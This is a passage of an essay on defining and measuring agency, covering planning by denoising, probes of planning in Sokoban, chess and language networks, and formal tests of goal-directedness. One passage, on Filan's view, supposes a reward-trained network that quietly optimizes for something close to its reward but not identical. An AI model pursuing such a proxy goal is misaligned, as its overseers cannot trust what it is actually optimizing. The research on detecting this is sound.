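The grid shows how denoising can choose a route. Suppose the training data contain only the two four-move paths, and we hold the start and the goal fixed. The columns are the same in both paths, so the sampler only has to find the rows of the three positions in between. Measured from the middle row, these are all +1 in one path and all −1 in the other. If the noisy values are a, b and c and the noise has variance s, the average clean value for each position is

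tanh((a + b + c) / s).

When s is above 3, the energy has a single valley, whose lowest point is a route straight through the blocked square. When s falls below 3, the valley splits into two, one for each real path. If the noisy values are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 when s is 0.25, the average is 0.96, so the sampler moves all three positions towards the upper path, including the one below the middle. The positions end up on the same path, although the sampler never compares two complete routes.

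*V-JEPA 2: Self-Supervised Video Models Enable Understanding, Prediction and Planning* (Assran et al., 2025) describes a model from Meta that keeps the four parts of the search separate. The team trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how an arm's movements change what its camera sees. The user provides a picture of the goal. The planner proposes 800 movements, and for each one the model predicts a list of numbers that summarizes the resulting camera image. A movement's energy is the difference between this list and the one for the goal picture. The planner samples new movements close to those with the lowest energy and does this ten times. The robot then carries out the chosen movement, takes a new camera image and plans again.

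Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. But the planner planned only one movement ahead, and for these tasks the researchers gave it pictures of intermediate stages as well as the goal. On the grid, such a planner would stay at the start if it were given only a picture of the goal. It would get round the obstacle if it were first given a picture of (2,1), but whoever chose that picture would have solved the hardest part of the problem.

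Networks that recall a picture, find a tour or plan a robot's movements can therefore use similar mathematics. They differ in what their states represent and in how the result is used. A state of Hopfield and Tank's network represents a tour, but the network doesn't carry out the tour. A phone that finds the quickest way home also searches over plans, but its owner does the driving. If Diffuser is connected to a robot, its states represent the robot's own future actions, and the robot carries them out. Plan search is therefore not enough for agency. A more plausible requirement is that a system searches over its own possible actions and acts on the result.

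### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Engineers know what Diffuser's states represent because they designed them. When a network has learned to act from rewards alone, researchers have to find out what its states represent. They often use probes, which are simple models trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations.

A successful probe does not prove that a network plans. We can use the position and velocity of a ball in Sommerer's double well to predict which well it will end up in, but the ball hasn't planned to go there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make a similar point about a language model that always continues with 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although producing them requires no planning.

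Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions in their study of a network that plays Sokoban. The network must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. Sokoban is a good test because a bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has no built-in model of the game and no built-in search procedure.

One of their probes read, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. The resulting arrows formed routes between boxes and targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the network stay still for five steps, the arrows predicted what it did later more accurately. The edits to its route described earlier satisfy the third condition. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, consisting mainly of selected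 examples in which the network appeared to abandon a route that would not work.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while search means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. On difficult levels, their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to change a box's direction, it changed as intended 49.3 percent of the time. This rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. A probe for the player's own path also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7.1 percent of the time, so much of what it could read had little effect on what the network did.

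The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Giving it six extra steps of computation at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that it circled to gain time. Its plans also improved faster while it was circling than at comparable moments when it was not. But a Hopfield network also gets closer to its answer when it runs longer, so benefiting from extra time does not show that a system compares plans. The researchers could not find a score for each plan or a mechanism for choosing between plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in their sense.

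A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the weights in a network of this type and found much of the missing mechanism. Some of the weights extend a possible route one square at a time, from the boxes and from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

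The channels that hold these routes affect how well the network plays. Erasing what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. After the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

This network seems to search over plans by settling. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it an agentic "mesa-optimizer", the term Hubinger and colleagues use for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The case for this is good but depends on how strictly we read "explicit". The stored routes contain no measure of their own length, and the network tends to settle on shorter ones because they connect a box to a target sooner. Breadth-first search on the grid also finds the shortest path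 first without measuring any path, and it would be odd to deny that it searches.

### Look-ahead in chess and language

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, studied the network without the search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) lists that version of the network as having 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. In positions with a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. When the researchers copied activations from slightly altered positions into the network, one square at a time, they found that its choice of move depended unusually strongly on the squares where later moves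 in the line would end.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it found the right move partway through and then chose another. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Jenner's tests still showed look-ahead in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to reduce the network's bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

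So a single network can look ahead without acting on the result. Jenner's evidence also does not establish search in the sense of the 2024 Sokoban study, since a network could represent one promising line without comparing it with others.

The same caution applies to language models. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word causes it both to say that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to say "accountant" must first say "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

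In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had got the article wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models produce "a" by default. The larger models also finished a couplet with a rhyme more than half the time, but they rarely prepared the rest of the line for the rhyming word. These experiments show that a model can have a target and take a step towards it, but they do not show it comparing several plans.

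### Acting well without searching

A program can find the best answer without trying alternatives or gradually improving an estimate. To minimize (x − 3)², for example, it can work out the slope, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x, which gives 3.

A robot could choose its actions in the same way. Suppose it throws balls at 20 metres per second and has to hit a target 30 metres away at the same height. Ignoring air resistance, the angle θ satisfies

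sin 2θ = gd / v²,

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, d is the distance and v is the speed. The robot can therefore calculate an angle of about 24 degrees directly. Another robot might simulate a throw for every tenth of a degree from 0 to 45 and choose the one that lands closest. The two would throw almost identically, and it is hard to see why only the second should count as an agent.

A better requirement is that a system chooses actions because of what it predicts they will achieve, whether it compares candidates or solves for the answer. This still excludes an ordinary thermostat. If someone tells the first robot that its arm now throws at 25 metres per second, it will change the angle to about 14 degrees. The thermostat can't use the information that its heater has become more powerful. It only switches the heater off sooner when the room warms up faster.

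A harder objection is that a trained system may act well without predicting anything at the time. On the grid, we could search in advance and store an arrow for each free square. A robot that followed the arrows would take the shortest path from anywhere. If the arrow at the start pointed down and someone then blocked (2,1), the robot would get stuck at (1,1), because the arrow there would still point to (2,1). A robot that searched again would change its route.

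Leela's network learned partly by predicting how often a separate search of this kind visited each possible move. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the network playing without that search reached a rating of 2,237 in rapid games on the website Lichess. Much of the searching had therefore happened during training, before these games. The network also looks ahead internally, so its skill does not come only from stored answers, but we could not have learned this from its results alone.

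People also act without working out each step. James points out that actions that once required conscious thought, such as buttoning a coat or playing the piano, can become automatic. A pianist might still count as an agent because she can stop and think when a key sticks, but a bacterium or a robot that only follows fixed rules cannot do this. If agency requires searching over plans, neither of them is an agent, however reliably they reach their goals.

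## Whether the difference lies in the system or in the description

A robot that follows stored arrows and a robot that searches for a route can make exactly the same moves. If an agent must search over plans, we have to look inside the two robots to know which of them is one. On another view, calling something an agent is a way of describing and predicting its behavior. That description fits both robots equally well, so their internal differences don't affect whether they count as agents.

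Filan takes the first view, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He would like a definition of optimization that someone could check against a program's source code without running it. This matters to him because engineers who train a network with rewards may get one that optimizes for something close to the reward but not identical to it, and they would want to know before using it.

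The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes the second view. He holds that a system is an agent to the extent that what he calls the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. Someone who adopts this stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. One alternative is the physical stance, which involves predicting the system's behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

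*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "switch on the heater when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits a game-playing computer, because the network that proposes AlphaGo's moves is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is a short description.

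Filan objects that anyone with a program's source code can compute its behaviour mechanically. The intentional stance would no longer help that person, so the program would stop being an optimizer as soon as someone understood it. A commenter accepts this conclusion and compares bacteria to the bubbles in boiling water, which also grow, split and die. The commenter thinks bubbles do not seem like agents because we know how they work. Ignorance may explain why some things look alive, but a chess program seems to be trying to win even to the programmer who wrote it.

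### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes makes a mistake. If an observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

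where M_g is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, and M_d is their probability if it is a device. Each is a weighted average over many possible descriptions. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves its weight.

If the best agent description and the best device description fit a rolling ball equally well, but the device description is ten bits shorter, the odds favour "device" by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. The probability that the ball is an agent is then about 0.1 percent. Watching the ball longer will not change this while both descriptions keep predicting equally well.

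The formula partly addresses Filan's point, because a description's weight depends on its length, not on whether the observer has it. AlphaGo's network would still look like an agent to someone with a complete list of its parameters, since having the list doesn't make it any shorter.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a general programming language, we can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a planner, a program that works out the best actions for a goal. The agent description can therefore be shorter than the shortest device description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider adding a penalty for computing time, which weakens this limit. However, device descriptions would then be penalised for calculations that agent descriptions are not, and everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating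 by counting the length of each goal twice, but nothing in a system's behaviour determines whether to count it twice or three times.

They tested a simpler version in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and from what was in the cell ahead, which allowed more than 10^14 different rules. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal, and all four goals had equal weight. Their results correspond to the following odds:

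| Behaviour | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |

The clumsy walk in the last row looked more like an agent's than the direct walk did, because its balloon was hard to reach and a longer path gives more evidence. The odds therefore do not measure how well a system pursues its goal.

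In another test, the system headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before it arrived. When the observer considered only agents with a single fixed goal, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. When the observer also allowed agents that occasionally change their minds, the odds for the same path were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

A Hopfield network is borderline under this test, much like a thermostat. We can say that each neuron takes the sign of its input, or that it takes the value that gives the lower energy. Both descriptions need the same weights, so they are about equally long. A robot with a complicated program and a simple goal clearly counts as an agent. But if a robot does the same job with a few rules such as "if the ball is to the left, move left", the device description may be shorter. Whether the robot counts as an agent then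 depends on how simply its engineers built it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare goal-seeking with pure chance instead of with a device. In their main example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves left or right. Let its utility U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A goal-seeking mouse in situation s makes move d with probability

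π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]).

The number β represents the mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better move more reliably. This is the most random behavior that achieves a given success rate, so the model includes no assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

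MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available moves and the average is over what the mouse really does. If it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, at which the model also does so 80 percent of the time. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

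A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Reversing a sign in the code of Flint's robot would therefore leave its score unchanged. This fits the natural view that the robot would then have a new goal rather than no goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

If nobody knows the goal, the observer tries a class of utility functions and keeps the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes pushed the system towards it. The best policy scored 37.8 for the programmed reward with one goal square, but only 18.9 with four, since more policies do well at an easier task. When they used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for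 the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares explained its behaviour better than the real reward did.

A ball in a valley can replace the mouse in the example. Let s be the side the ball starts on, let d be the direction it rolls, and let U be 1 if it reaches the bottom and −1 otherwise. The ball always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. A neuron in the four-neuron Hopfield network also scores 0.69 at every update if its utility is minus the energy, because it always takes the value that gives the lower energy.

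MacDermott and colleagues recognize that any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, provided that the class of utility functions is rich enough. They therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness towards other variables. They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility that it cannot affect. If we exclude a Hopfield network's neurons, it has nothing left to affect and scores zero, whereas the robot still affects the ball. So the score can separate the two, but only after the observer has decided that a target must lie outside the system. This is the same criterion as steering the outside world, and it also depends on where we draw the boundary.

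*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) offers further problem cases. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. The score should be zero, since every policy does equally well. But a mouse that longed to reach the black hole would also score zero. A low score therefore means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which is also how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it.

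Another difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or just to stop being hungry, and it would make the same moves in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a chosen model fits a system. Their example does not establish that much, because further experiments could resolve some of the ambiguity. If we replaced the cheese with bread, a hungry mouse would still go to it and a mouse that wanted only cheese would not.

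### Beliefs, rewards and internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do look inside the system. They ask whether its internal workings are consistent with an interpretation as a rational agent, and not whether that interpretation predicts best. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state of things and receives only signals about it. Its actions affect the hidden state, and it earns rewards that depend on that state and on what it does. A machine solves such a problem if it meets two conditions:

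- Each internal state m corresponds to a belief ψ(m), which gives a probability to every possible hidden state. When a signal arrives, the machine must move to an internal state whose belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires.
- The machine's output in state m must be π*(ψ(m)), the action that maximizes expected total reward given that belief, with later rewards counting for less.

These conditions are stricter than those in Virgo and colleagues' theorem about regulators. In that theorem, a regulator's beliefs only list the possible states of the environment and are not paired with goals.

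In one example, the machine's state is a single number m between 0 and 1. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. The observer interprets m as the probability that the hidden state is A rather than B, so m = 0 means the hidden state is certainly B. At m = 0, the machine takes action 1, after which A and B are equally likely. Signal 1 then has a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, so if the machine receives signal 1, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's update rule, which is just a formula for the next value of m, also moves m from 0 to 0.25.

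Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation. The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation. A machine can be completely wrong about its surroundings and still be an agent, as long as its beliefs and actions are consistent with each other.

This freedom makes the conditions easy to meet. For any deterministic machine, we can choose a problem in which the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, and the reward is 1 for whatever the machine outputs in that state and 0 for anything else. The machine's beliefs are then always correct and its actions are always optimal. A Hopfield network qualifies if we treat the choice of which neuron updates next as its input.

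We could require the hidden state to be something real outside the machine. This would exclude the Hopfield network, but it would also exclude most robots, because the conditions demand exact Bayesian updating and perfect decisions. Biehl and Virgo do not claim these requirements are realistic for living things, and they leave approximate reasoning aside. To separate the robot from the network, an observer has to restrict the choice of problems and decide how many mistakes to allow.

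*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) returns to interpreting only what a system does, without reference to its internal state. Such a theory must treat the robot with stored arrows the same as the robot that searches if both respond identically to every input.

### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose testing whether a system would have adapted its behaviour if its actions had had different effects. In their example, a mouse does best to go right because the cheese is usually there. If researchers put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, it goes left instead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test. A thermostat also fails, because it would still switch its heater on in a cold room even if the heater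 cooled the room. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cools, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a trained network with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the training process is, since it would have produced different weights in a different environment.

This test avoids a weakness that Kenton and colleagues see in the comparison between agents and devices. That comparison is based only on what a system actually does, so a rock that blocks a pipe perfectly might pass for an agent that wants to stop the water.

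A Hopfield network with fixed weights fails the test. The Hebbian rule that sets the weights also fails, because it computes them from the patterns alone and would give the same weights if the neurons responded to their inputs in the opposite way. Only the person who chose the rule would adapt. If someone reverses a robot's motors, a robot that detects the change and revises its plans passes, but one that keeps driving the wrong way fails, as the thermostat does. A network with fixed weights might also pass if its inputs carried information about the change and it had learned in training to use such information.

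The observer still has choices to make. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the observer includes its designers in the system. The method also requires researchers to label some variables, such as the chance of slipping on the ice, as "mechanisms" that determine how other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method finds an agent in the mouse example with these labels but not without them, although the causal model is essentially the same. Their own score has the opposite weakness, since it considers only the situations a system normally encounters. They suggest that measuring it under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help distinguish a system's real goals from ones that happen to fit its behavior.

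### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can do without such choices. They start from a definition based on the work of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which requires an agent to have a boundary, to be the source of its own actions, to have a goal and to adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer:

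- Boundary: a person who feels their way with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Source of action: whether a system causes its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.
- Goal: a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, and we could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
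- Adaptation: a thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so we can also say that it follows a fixed rule and never adapts.

Abel and colleagues call this set of four choices a reference frame. They conclude that agency depends on the frame because each part of its definition does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work.

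*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) gives reasons to resist this conclusion, although it does not reply to Abel and colleagues directly. It objects to the intentional stance because predicting behaviour is different from explaining what causes it, and because the stance's verdicts vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It calls for a theory that identifies the mechanism that starts an action. In its model, the system's desires follow their own laws and set targets, and feedback control brings the system's physical parts into line with those targets. Movement stops when the system meets a target and resumes when the target changes. A robot that chooses a new destination after each delivery works a little like this, but a Hopfield network with fixed weights has no separate target to change. However, someone still has to decide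 which features of the robot's circuits count as its targets, so the proposal does not clearly escape the argument about frames.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent, because something outside the system may prevent it from acting. A brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out its intentions. A person strapped to a bed may lie as still as a stone, so a test that considers only movement cannot distinguish them. This supports Filan's demand to look inside the system but leaves open what to look for.

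The most doubtful step in Abel and colleagues' argument is the move from saying that agency depends on a choice of frame to calling that choice arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another, and observers in every frame agree about whether two trains collide. Abel and colleagues give no rules for converting verdicts about agency between frames. They also leave open which frames are better, although they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose.

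An observer chooses the boundary between a system and its outside world, but the way the system works can still determine whether it passes the disturbance test. Three neurons of the four-neuron network fail the test even when we count the fourth as their outside world, whereas the robot passes when we count the ball as its outside world.
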